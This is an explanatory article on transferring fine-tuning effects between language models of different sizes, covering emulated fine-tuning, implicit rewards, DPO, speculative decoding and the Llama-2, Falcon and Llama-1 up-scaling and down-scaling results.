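# Transferring fine-tuning effects between language models of different sizes

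## What fine-tuning changes and what it means to transfer it

Fine-tuning is further training that turns a language model that can only continue text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or works through mathematical problems. Fine-tuning a large model costs much more than fine-tuning a small one, so since 2023 researchers have looked for ways to fine-tune a model of one size and transfer the effect to a model of another size. To do this, they need to separate what fine-tuning changed from what the model had already learned.

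### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pre-training runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has 405 billion weights. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush's name and then runs on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model of the same size, produces Bush's name, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, but tuning changed what came after it.

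Developers now use three kinds of fine-tuning, usually one after another. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers, still predicting one token at a time. In preference tuning, people compare whole answers and the model trains towards the ones they prefer, often using a second model trained to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human comparison with a program, such as a unit test or a check against the known answer, so it suits mathematics and code. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes the three as teaching form, taste and judgment.

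Training a leading model takes tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and computing, by Lambert's account, and preference tuning costs far more than simple supervised tuning. Ordinary tuning also takes more memory than running a model, because it has to store a gradient and the optimizer's running statistics for each weight, on top of the weights themselves. A machine that can run a large model therefore often can't tune it. Outsiders can't tune many models directly, because the owners keep the weights private and sell only the output. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) give GPT-4 as their example in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*.

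### Logits and the fine-tuning shift

At each step a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, using log-probabilities instead of logits gives the same final distribution.

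Now take a model before and after tuning, feed both versions the same text, and subtract. The difference in log-probabilities, token by token, is the fine-tuning shift. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, write out the identity that makes it useful:

$$\ell_{\text{tuned}} = \ell_{\text{base}} + (\ell_{\text{tuned}} - \ell_{\text{base}})$$

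As written, this is trivially true, but it becomes a method when the bracketed term comes from a model of a different size. For instance, we can imitate a tuned 70B model by taking the 70B base model and adding the shift measured between a 7B base model and its tuned version.

An example with invented numbers shows the hoped-for result of transfer. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and only three next tokens are possible. One is "What", which would begin another question, as in a list of quiz questions.

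| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Shift | Large base + shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| Sydney | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| What | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

After softmax, the large base model ranks Canberra above Sydney but puts 67% on "What", so it doesn't answer the question. The small tuned model answers, but puts 60% on Sydney. Adding the difference between the small tuned and small base models to the large base model puts 72% on Canberra. The small model's error was present both before and after tuning, so the subtraction removed it and left the tendency to answer.

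The numbers in this example were chosen so that the transfer would work. If tuning had raised "Sydney" by 3 points in the small model, the sum would have favoured Sydney by 4.0 to 3.5, and the error would have transferred along with the habit. The algebra doesn't guarantee that tuning changes a small model the way it would change a large one. Whether it does, and for which kinds of tuning, has to be tested by experiment. The models also need the same vocabulary, because otherwise the subtraction has no matching entries. Hayase and colleagues get around this by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes.

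Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call the shift a "behavior delta" in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They also interpret it as an implicit reward, the reward function that the tuned model behaves as if it had been trained on. They use "up-scaling" for applying a small model's shift to a larger base model, and "down-scaling" for applying a large model's shift to a smaller one.

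### How much of the text the shift touches

Fine-tuning seems to change little at most token positions, which is one reason to think a small model could supply the shift. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) takes responses written by Llama-2-chat, a tuned model, and looks up each token in the base model's ranking for that position. On average, the base model also ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic, such as discourse markers, while tokens that carried knowledge were mainly at positions that had not shifted.

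As with the chat model, reinforcement learning on checkable answers leaves most next-token predictions almost unchanged, but the few changes account for the gain in accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after such training, using solutions that the tuned versions wrote to competition mathematics problems. The next-token distribution showed almost no change at more than 83% of positions with one training method, and at more than 98% with another, more tightly constrained one. Supervised tuning of the same base model changed the distribution at far more positions. Putting a small fraction of the tuned model's tokens into the base model's text gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, and putting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the tuned model's text lowered accuracy to the base level.

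So a borrowed shift has to change almost nothing over most of a solution, which is easy, but it also has to be right at the few positions where training changed the predictions a lot. A shift that is close to the true one on average could still fail at those positions. *Sparse but Critical* also finds that training mostly moved probability there among tokens that were already candidates in the base model. If that holds generally, the larger model in an up-scaling experiment will often already have the needed token among its candidates.

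### KL divergence

Several of the methods need a number for how far one distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows as $P$ puts weight where $Q$ puts little. It isn't symmetric. In the Australian example the divergence of the shifted distribution from the large base model's is about 0.98 with natural logarithms, and taken the other way round it is about 1.92. The order matters in training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a target that has two humps and a learner that can only form one. Forward KL, with the target as $P$, makes the learner spread itself over both humps and the empty ground between them; reverse KL makes it settle on one. In reinforcement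 learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

### Distillation and on-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. In classical distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These carry more information than a single correct answer because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely. Where only the teacher's text is available, the student trains on that. Either way, the student copies all of the teacher's behaviour, which is usually desirable when the teacher is the larger model. When a small tuned model teaches a large one, however, the large model also copies the small model's gaps in knowledge. Transferring only the fine-tuning shift is attractive because it leaves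 out at least some of those gaps.

Another weakness of ordinary distillation is that the student trains on text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng cite an older result on imitation learning that a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's examples can, in the worst case, grow into a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, because each mistake leads to situations the examples never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores it. A common score for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. However, a low score doesn't show which token would have been better, and a teacher can be unreliable partway through a mistaken argument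 that it would never have begun.

### Four routes from one model to another

The most direct way to transfer the effects of fine-tuning is to combine model outputs during generation. For each token, one runs the large base model and the tuned and untuned versions of a small model, adds the difference between the small models' logits (tuned minus untuned) to the large model's logits, and samples from the result. This changes no weights, so in principle it works on a private model if the owner reveals enough of the token probabilities. Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 with only the five most likely tokens visible at each step. The drawback is that all three models must run throughout generation.

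Researchers used this arithmetic before they applied it to transfer. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) added the logits of an "expert" tuned on harmless comments to those of GPT-2, subtracted the logits of an "anti-expert" tuned on toxic comments, and found that small experts could steer larger models. Contrastive decoding (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's to get less repetitive text. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model.

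A developer who can change the target model's weights may prefer to train it on the shift. The pair of smaller models is then needed only during training. Song and Zheng describe two such methods from 2026. Direct-OPD trains a student on the change that reinforcement learning made in a different model, the teacher, while W2S-OPD uses the difference between a stronger and a weaker small model. Both apply the change to the student's own base model.

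Training on weaker models' labels or answers does not use the shift at all. A weaker model answers a set of questions, and the stronger model trains on those answers, so the method needs only the weaker model's text.

Fine-tuning can also be transferred by subtracting the untuned weights from the tuned ones and adding the difference to another model. Normally the difference can't be added to a model of another size, because the weight matrices have different shapes. Making the small model by removing weights from the large one solves this, because each remaining weight has a known position in the full model.

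The phrase "weak-to-strong" is used for two of these routes, and results for one are poor evidence about the other. In W2S-OPD, it means transferring the difference between two small models to the target, so both small models can be worse than the target. In work on weak labels, it means training a stronger model on a weaker model's answers, including the errors, to see whether the stronger model ends up better than its supervisor.

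### Measuring what a transfer recovers

The natural yardstick is the target model tuned directly. Liu and colleagues measure the "gap closed":

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{target with transfer} - \text{untuned target}}{\text{directly tuned target} - \text{untuned target}}$$

On GSM, a set of arithmetic word problems, the untuned Llama-2 70B model scored 9.6%. Adding the shift from a 7B pair raised its score to 32.0%, while Meta's directly tuned version scored 51.8%. The transfer therefore closed 22.4 of the 42.2 points between the untuned and directly tuned models, or 53%. This percentage exceeds 100% when transfer beats direct tuning, as it did on one test of truthfulness.

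The formula can also overstate the benefit of transfer, because it gives credit for gains that the small tuned model, which is available anyway, achieves by itself. That model alone scored 23.0% on the same problems, which the formula would count as closing 32% of the gap. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended instructions, the untuned 70B model won only 3.7% of comparisons because base models struggle to address instructions. The 7B chat model alone would close 91% of that gap, and adding its shift to the 70B model raises the figure to 97%. In their own experiments, Mitchell and colleagues use a stricter scale that sets zero at the small tuned model's score instead of the untuned target's. On that scale, the 53% on arithmetic becomes 31%.

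## Emulated fine-tuning: the method

Emulated fine-tuning adds a small model's shift to a large base model. Mitchell and colleagues named the method and derived it from reinforcement learning in a paper they posted in October 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024. Their derivation determines how much weight each model gets in the sum, and makes it fairly easy to see which assumptions the transfer requires.

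### Fine-tuning as reward maximisation

Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose a developer has a reward function $r(x,y)$ that scores answers, and wants a model that earns a high reward without moving far from the base model. The developer then looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

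The number $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the base model. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check the solution, we can rewrite the quantity to maximise as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum occurs when the divergence is zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$.

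For example, a base model might answer half the time and ramble half the time, with a reward of 1 for answering and 0 for rambling. With $\beta = 1$, the best model answers 73% of the time. Halving $\beta$ raises that to 88%, while a larger penalty of $\beta = 5$ lowers it to 55%.

The solution starts from a reward and gives a model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to start from a model and give a reward:

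$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards that differ only by such a term lead to the same optimal model, so the term can be dropped.

For any tuned model, we can define a reward $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{tuned}}/\pi_{\text{base}})$. Substituting this reward into the solution gives back the tuned model, because the exponential undoes the logarithm, $\beta$ cancels, and $Z(x)$ equals 1. Every tuned model is therefore the best possible model for this reward, which is called its implicit reward. Because the value of $\beta$ doesn't affect this identity, Mitchell and colleagues set it to 1, which makes the implicit reward the same as the fine-tuning shift.

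This holds even when training did not use a reward. The Vicuna models in the experiments, for instance, came from supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

### Swapping in a base model of another size

The identity splits a tuned model into two factors, the base model and the exponential of the implicit reward. Emulated fine-tuning takes the base model from one size and the reward from another. For up-scaling, the formula is

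$$\tilde\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}}(y|x)\; \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is no longer 1, because the two base models don't cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the large base model's log-probabilities and the small pair's shift. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the swap as a change to the KL penalty. The reward still comes from the small pair, but the penalty now keeps the model close to the large base model.

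Contrastive decoding weights the model it subtracts by a constant that the user has to choose. In emulated fine-tuning, this constant is 1, which follows from the derivation.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the formula with a user who asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The numbers below are invented but follow the same pattern. Only three answers are possible, and one is a year, which would answer a different question.

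| Answer | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Small tuned ÷ small base | Large base × ratio | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Wrong city | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| A year | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The large base model ranks the right city above the wrong one, but its most likely continuation is a year. The small tuned model is most likely to answer with the wrong city. Tuning multiplied the probability of each city by 1.8 and cut that of the year to a fifth, so the ratio column favors naming a city without favoring either one. Applying these ratios to the large base model gives the right city a probability of 64%.

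In the combination, the odds of the right city against the wrong one equal the large base model's odds (3 to 1) times the factor by which tuning changed the small model's odds. That factor is 1 here, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. The wrong city would be more likely only if tuning had moved the small model's odds towards it by more than a factor of three.

### What the derivation guarantees

The formula provably returns the exact tuned model when only one model size is used. With two sizes, it provably returns the model that maximizes the small pair's reward minus a penalty for diverging from the large base model.

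Neither of them proves that the small pair's reward is the right one for the large model. A large model tuned directly has its own implicit reward, and the emulation reproduces that model only if the two rewards differ by at most a constant for each prompt. This would hold, for example, if a developer trained both sizes on the same reward with the same $\beta$ and both reached the optimum. The shift would then be $r/\beta$ in each, and up-scaling would be exact.

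Real training stops short of the optimum, though, and supervised tuning doesn't fit this case even in principle. Given enough examples, a small and a large model would both approach the distribution of the example answers. Because they start from different base models, their shifts must differ. The identity also requires little of the tuned model. Even a model tuned on gibberish has an implicit reward, which favors gibberish.

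Chijiwa and colleagues consider a variant of the method in which the reward is a separate trained network, and prove a bound on how much the tuned model changes when the base model is replaced. If the KL divergence from the old base model to the new one is at most $\varepsilon$, and the reward isn't too extreme, then the divergence between the two resulting tuned models is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This is somewhat reassuring for someone replacing a base model with a slightly newer one. It is less useful for up-scaling, because people choose a 70B base model precisely when its predictions differ from the 7B model's. The bound also covers only the size of the change in behaviour, without distinguishing improvements from regressions.

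*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well implicit rewards work on unfamiliar text. It compares them with explicit reward models, which are the same language models with an added output layer that scores an answer. The researchers trained both kinds on the same preference data, starting from six models of 1B to 8B parameters, and measured how often each ranked the better of two answers higher. Implicit rewards did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to a reliance on particular tokens, so training that raises the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a differently worded equivalent unchanged, or even lower it.

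This raises some worry about up-scaling, since a large base model may well phrase things in ways the small pair would not. The evidence is indirect, because ranking finished answers isn't the same as reweighting another model's next-token probabilities.

In another, more encouraging experiment, they trained a 1B model's implicit reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the reward ranked a true cycle above a false one 99.3% of the time, although the same model generated no correct cycles. So an implicit reward can favour right answers that its own model fails to produce, as up-scaling to a more capable base model would require.

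### Generating one token at a time

The formula applies to whole answers, and nobody can compute it in that form because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply it to one token at a time and normalise over the vocabulary. This approximation ignores how the rest of the answer would turn out. Each step performs the three-model addition already described, then appends the sampled token to all three models' inputs.

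Hayase and colleagues' byte-level conversion removes the need for a shared vocabulary. They used it to apply the shift from a 1B OLMo 2 pair to Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from another developer. The combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the 1B tuned model.

Up-scaling requires one pass through the large model and two through the small one for every token. A 70B model plus two 7B models has 84B parameters, only a fifth more than the 70B model alone, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that the overhead shrinks as the size gap grows. The overhead they measured at this gap was larger than a fifth. The combination produced about 6 tokens a second, against 9.3 for a 70B model alone and 28.0 for the 7B chat model. Because the 7B model is only about three times as fast as the 70B one, the two extra passes add more time than the parameter count suggests. Down-scaling is slower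 still because it needs two passes through the large model, and it requires a large tuned model that one could use instead.

### Speculative decoding

Text generation is slow mainly because the model must produce tokens one at a time. Checking existing text is much faster, since a transformer can compute its predictions for every position in a passage in a single pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model therefore drafts a block of tokens, and the slow model checks the whole block at once.

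In up-scaling, the small tuned model is the obvious drafter if it usually agrees with the combination, and it seems to. In an answer about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower, Mitchell and colleagues found that the two distributions differed sharply in the calorie figure and one word of the caveat that followed, and very little elsewhere.

The 7B chat model drafts a block of tokens, and then each of the two base models processes the block in one pass. This gives the combined distribution at every drafted position. The program samples a token from each distribution and keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first mismatch. If the first drafted token doesn't match, the program uses the sampled token instead.

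This works even where many tokens are almost equally likely because Mitchell and colleagues fix the random seed at each position, so that similar distributions tend to give the same token. Independent draws would usually differ there, even from identical distributions. The output is identical to what slow generation would have produced.

The speed test used a 7B chat model up-scaled to a 70B base and two sets of prompts: everyday requests from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dialogues and questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5).

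| Tokens drafted per block | None | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-Harmless, tokens a second | 6.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| ELI5, tokens a second | 6.1 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.2 |

Blocks of eight tokens were fastest, at 2.3 and 2.5 times the original speed. Longer blocks are more likely to contain a mismatch, and the rest of the draft after a mismatch is discarded. At its fastest, the combination ran faster than the 70B chat model generating one token at a time. That comparison favors the combination, because a 70B chat model can also use the 7B chat model as a drafter.

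Most speculative decoding uses a different check, and Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Speculative Ensemble* that it also works for combined models. If the drafter gave a token probability $q$ and the combination gives it $p$, the program accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the combination does. The text then follows the combined distribution exactly, although a given run may not match slow generation word for word.

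The acceptance rate is one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, it is 67%. The small tuned model proposes the wrong city too often, and the check rejects about 60% of those proposals. Fu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.11 to 2.23 times for contrastive decoding. They also prove that a suitable choice of drafter and block length never slows generation, but their proof covers only weighted averages of probabilities. Emulated fine-tuning uses a product of ratios, which has no guaranteed minimum acceptance rate.

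Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, found that the drafter shouldn't try to anticipate the subtraction, at least with the very light drafters they studied. At 81% of positions the subtracted model made only a small difference to the leading token, while the drafter's own errors were large at nearly half of all positions, so training it to anticipate the subtraction brought no consistent gain. Using the subtracted model only for the check gave average speedups of 1.65 to 1.95 times in their main 8B settings. One of those settings combines a tuned 8B model with its own base, which amplifies the fine-tuning shift within one size rather than transferring it between sizes, so the figures are only a rough guide to up-scaling. The scheme of Mitchell and colleagues already works this way, drafting without the small base model.

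Chijiwa and colleagues reduce the computation in another way, by replacing the small pair with a single network. They add the network's output to a frozen base model's log-probabilities and train the network with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so that the network itself becomes the reward. At generation time, it can be added to any base model with the same vocabulary. This method requires running one extra model instead of two, and its accuracy is comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning on arithmetic word problems and instruction following. However, the network has to be trained for this purpose, whereas emulated fine-tuning works with tuned models that are already public.

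### Truncating unreliable ratios

Up-scaling is equivalent to multiplying the small tuned model's probabilities by the ratio of the large base model's probabilities to the small base model's. That ratio can be badly wrong for rare tokens. If the large base model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the small one gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, even though neither estimate is very reliable. Multiplying by that ratio could make a nonsensical token likely enough to be sampled.

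Mitchell and colleagues tried to guard against this by taking the small tuned model's most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to a threshold such as 0.95, and setting the ratio to 1 for every other token. Ordinary top-p sampling would exclude those other tokens, but this method keeps them at the probability the small tuned model gave them, without the adjustment. They used GPT-4 to count factual errors and score helpfulness out of 100.

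| Threshold | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

The best setting removed about one error in every 90 prompts, and the other two added about one in every 20. Helpfulness hardly changed. One plausible explanation for the extra errors is that a tighter threshold also discards the large model's correction where it is most useful, when the small tuned model assigns the right token a low probability. The table has no error bars, and the best result is very close to the result without truncation, so it's hard to conclude more than that up-scaling does reasonably well without truncation.

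### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Because the shift is a separate term in the sum, one can also change it while the model is generating. Mitchell and colleagues used this to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when, for example, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars. Ordinary fine-tuning sets that balance once, during training.

They started from Llama-2 7B and tuned two copies, one on the part of Anthropic's dialogue data where people had chosen the more helpful of two answers, the other on the part where they had chosen the more harmless one. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), from the paper by Rafailov and colleagues. DPO assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards, and it uses the implicit reward in that role. For a preferred answer $y_w$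 and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and drops out of the difference. Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. For these two models, then, the implicit reward is more than a reinterpretation after the fact, because DPO fitted it directly to people's choices.

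At generation time, a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two rewards:

$$r_\lambda = \lambda\, r_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{harmless}}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives pure helpfulness, and setting it to 0 gives pure harmlessness. If the base model is the 7B model, its log-probabilities cancel out of the sum, leaving a weighted average of the two tuned models' log-probabilities, so only two models have to run. With a 70B base model, nothing cancels, and generation requires four models: the large base model, the small base model and the two tuned models.

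GPT-4 judged the answers for helpfulness and harmfulness. It scored helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. At 7B, varying $\lambda$ produced a smooth trade-off, with more helpful settings also giving harmful answers more often. Up-scaling to the 70B base made the model more helpful at any given rate of harmful answers, without further training of any model.

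## Emulated fine-tuning: small-to-large against large-to-small

Emulated fine-tuning can use either the smaller or the larger model as its base, so it can transfer tuning in both directions. Mitchell and colleagues used it to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They measured what improves when only the base model is larger and when only the fine-tuning shift comes from a larger model.

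### The Yo-Yo Ma example in reverse

Down-scaling multiplies the small base model's probabilities by the ratio of the large tuned model's probabilities to the large base model's. Applying this to the birthplace example also requires a large tuned model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it gives the right city 72%, the wrong city 24% and a year 4%.

| Answer | Small base | Large base | Large tuned | Large tuned ÷ large base | Small base × ratio | Normalised |
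|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Wrong city | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| A year | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The down-scaled model answers with a city 97% of the time, compared with 90% for the small tuned model and 86% for the up-scaled one. But as in the upward example, the odds between the cities are the same as in the base model, which here favors the wrong city 3 to 2.

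There is little reason to use down-scaling in a product, because anyone who has the large tuned model can use it directly and, in this example, get the right city 72% of the time instead of 39%. A developer who wants a small model that behaves like a large one has to train the small model. Down-scaling is useful in research because it changes the size of the model that supplies the shift while keeping the base model fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning can't do that, since tuning a larger model changes both at once.

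### Models, prompts and scoring

The experiment used three model families. The Llama-2 models were 7B and 70B, with Meta's chat versions as the tuned models. The Falcon models were 7B and 180B, also with the developer's tuned versions. The Llama-1 base models were 7B and 65B, and the tuned models were Vicuna 7B and 33B, because Vicuna had no larger version.

This makes the Llama-1 results harder to interpret. The "large tuned model" is only half the size of the large base model used in up-scaling. Calculating the shift correctly for the 33B Vicuna also requires the 33B base model, which Mitchell and colleagues don't list among the models they used. If they subtracted the 65B base model instead, the result would mix the effects of tuning and size.

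In each family, four systems answered the same prompts: the small tuned model, the large tuned model, the up-scaled combination and the down-scaled one. Of these prompts, 256 came from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (HH) dialogues and 256 from ELI5. The HH prompts were all opening messages, so that GPT-4 would not be judging another chatbot's earlier replies. The ELI5 prompts, which include questions about science and politics, tend to be harder.

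GPT-4 rated helpfulness as in the trade-off experiment. For factual accuracy it counted the inaccuracies in each response. In both cases it had to give its reasoning before the number. Mitchell and colleagues then put the averages on their stricter scale, with the small tuned model at 0 and the large one at 1:

$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{\text{system} - \text{small tuned}}{\text{large tuned} - \text{small tuned}}$$

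With error counts, both differences are negative when accuracy improves, so fewer errors still give a higher score. If the small tuned model made 0.8 errors per response, the large one 0.4 and the combination 0.5, the combination would score 0.75.

### Results by family and dataset

| Prompts | Family | Factual accuracy, up-scaled | Factual accuracy, down-scaled | Helpfulness, up-scaled | Helpfulness, down-scaled |
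|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Llama-1 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| HH | Llama-2 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| HH | Falcon | 0.58 | −2.39 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ELI5 | Llama-1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ELI5 | Llama-2 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| ELI5 | Falcon | 0.58 | −1.53 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Published average | | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

On average, up-scaling recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy and 30% of the gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling did roughly the reverse. It scored higher than up-scaling on helpfulness in all six settings, while up-scaling scored higher on accuracy in every setting except Llama-1 on ELI5. Up-scaling always improved on the small tuned model, though it barely improved helpfulness for Llama-1 on ELI5.

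The published average for down-scaled accuracy is 0.31, but the six values have a mean of −0.35. The mean is 0.31 only if both Falcon results count as zero. Without Falcon, the averages for accuracy are 0.72 for up-scaling and 0.46 for down-scaling, and the averages for helpfulness are 0.30 for up-scaling and 0.77 for down-scaling.

So the helpfulness result doesn't depend on Falcon, but the accuracy result partly does. In the two Llama families, a shift from a larger pair recovered almost half of the factual gain even though the base model had only 7B parameters. The invented example can't show this, because tuning there favours both cities equally. If tuning a large model favours right answers more than wrong ones, its shift transfers some of the model's knowledge as well as its behaviour.

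### Knowledge from pre-training, helpfulness from fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues take the results as evidence for the already common view that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training and that fine-tuning makes it do the task the user set. But the experiment varies the size of the model behind each term in the sum, and the two terms don't correspond exactly to the two training stages. The shift of a 70B pair, for example, also depends on what the 70B model learned in pre-training.

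They also strengthened the base model's contribution directly, by multiplying the difference between the large and small base models' log-probabilities by 1.2 and 1.5. With Llama-2 on ELI5, this closed nearly all of the remaining accuracy gap between the combination and the 70B chat model. Helpfulness fell somewhat but stayed above the 7B chat model's. This is roughly what the view predicts, since the multiplier gives the base models more weight relative to the tuning.

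A test on code, with unit tests instead of GPT-4 as the judge, gave a similar result. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the 7B chat model solved 12.8% and the 70B chat model 28.0%. Ordinary up-scaling reached 22.0%, and the multiplier of 1.5 raised that to 25.6%, which closed 84% of the gap between the two chat models. But the 70B base model solved 20.7% without any tuning. Direct tuning added 7.3 percentage points to that score, while ordinary up-scaling added 1.3 and the stronger version added 4.9. Most of the improvement over the 7B chat model was therefore skill that the large base model already had. There was no down-scaled run on code for comparison.

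*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) provides separate evidence, since it tests the small pair from the Llama-1 experiment. Without worked examples in the prompt, the right answer appeared somewhere in 35.2% of the 7B base model's responses and 33.3% of Vicuna's. But only 14.7% of the base model's responses matched the expected answer exactly, compared with 24.7% of Vicuna's. Tuning seems to have taught the model to give answers in the right form rather than taught it new facts. I wouldn't draw any conclusion from the slight drop in the first measure, because the base model's responses were longer and so had more room to include the right answer.

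Fine-tuning can still affect how much of its knowledge a model uses. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that tuning a model on facts it already knew well gave better results on new questions than tuning it on facts it knew less well. The gain was 7% on the exam-style test MMLU, and 6% and 4% on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and EntityQuestions. The proposed explanation is that tuning on poorly known facts rewards plausible guessing, which the model then uses in place of recall. A shift could therefore improve accuracy without containing any facts, and this may be part of what the larger Llama pairs passed down.

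### Small differences and an imperfect judge

The scaled scores don't show how large the differences were. For Llama-2 on ELI5, Mitchell and colleagues also plot unscaled results for the chat models and the up-scaled combinations, which range from roughly 0.5 to 0.9 errors per response and from 75 to 82 on helpfulness. The gap between the 7B and 70B chat models is therefore at most about 0.4 errors and 7 helpfulness points, and the scaled helpfulness scores of 0.40 and 0.69 for the two directions differ by at most about 2 unscaled points. If single ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two independent averages over 256 prompts would have a standard error of 1.8 points. One such comparison is weak evidence, but six that all favour down-scaling are more convincing, even though they share models and a judge.

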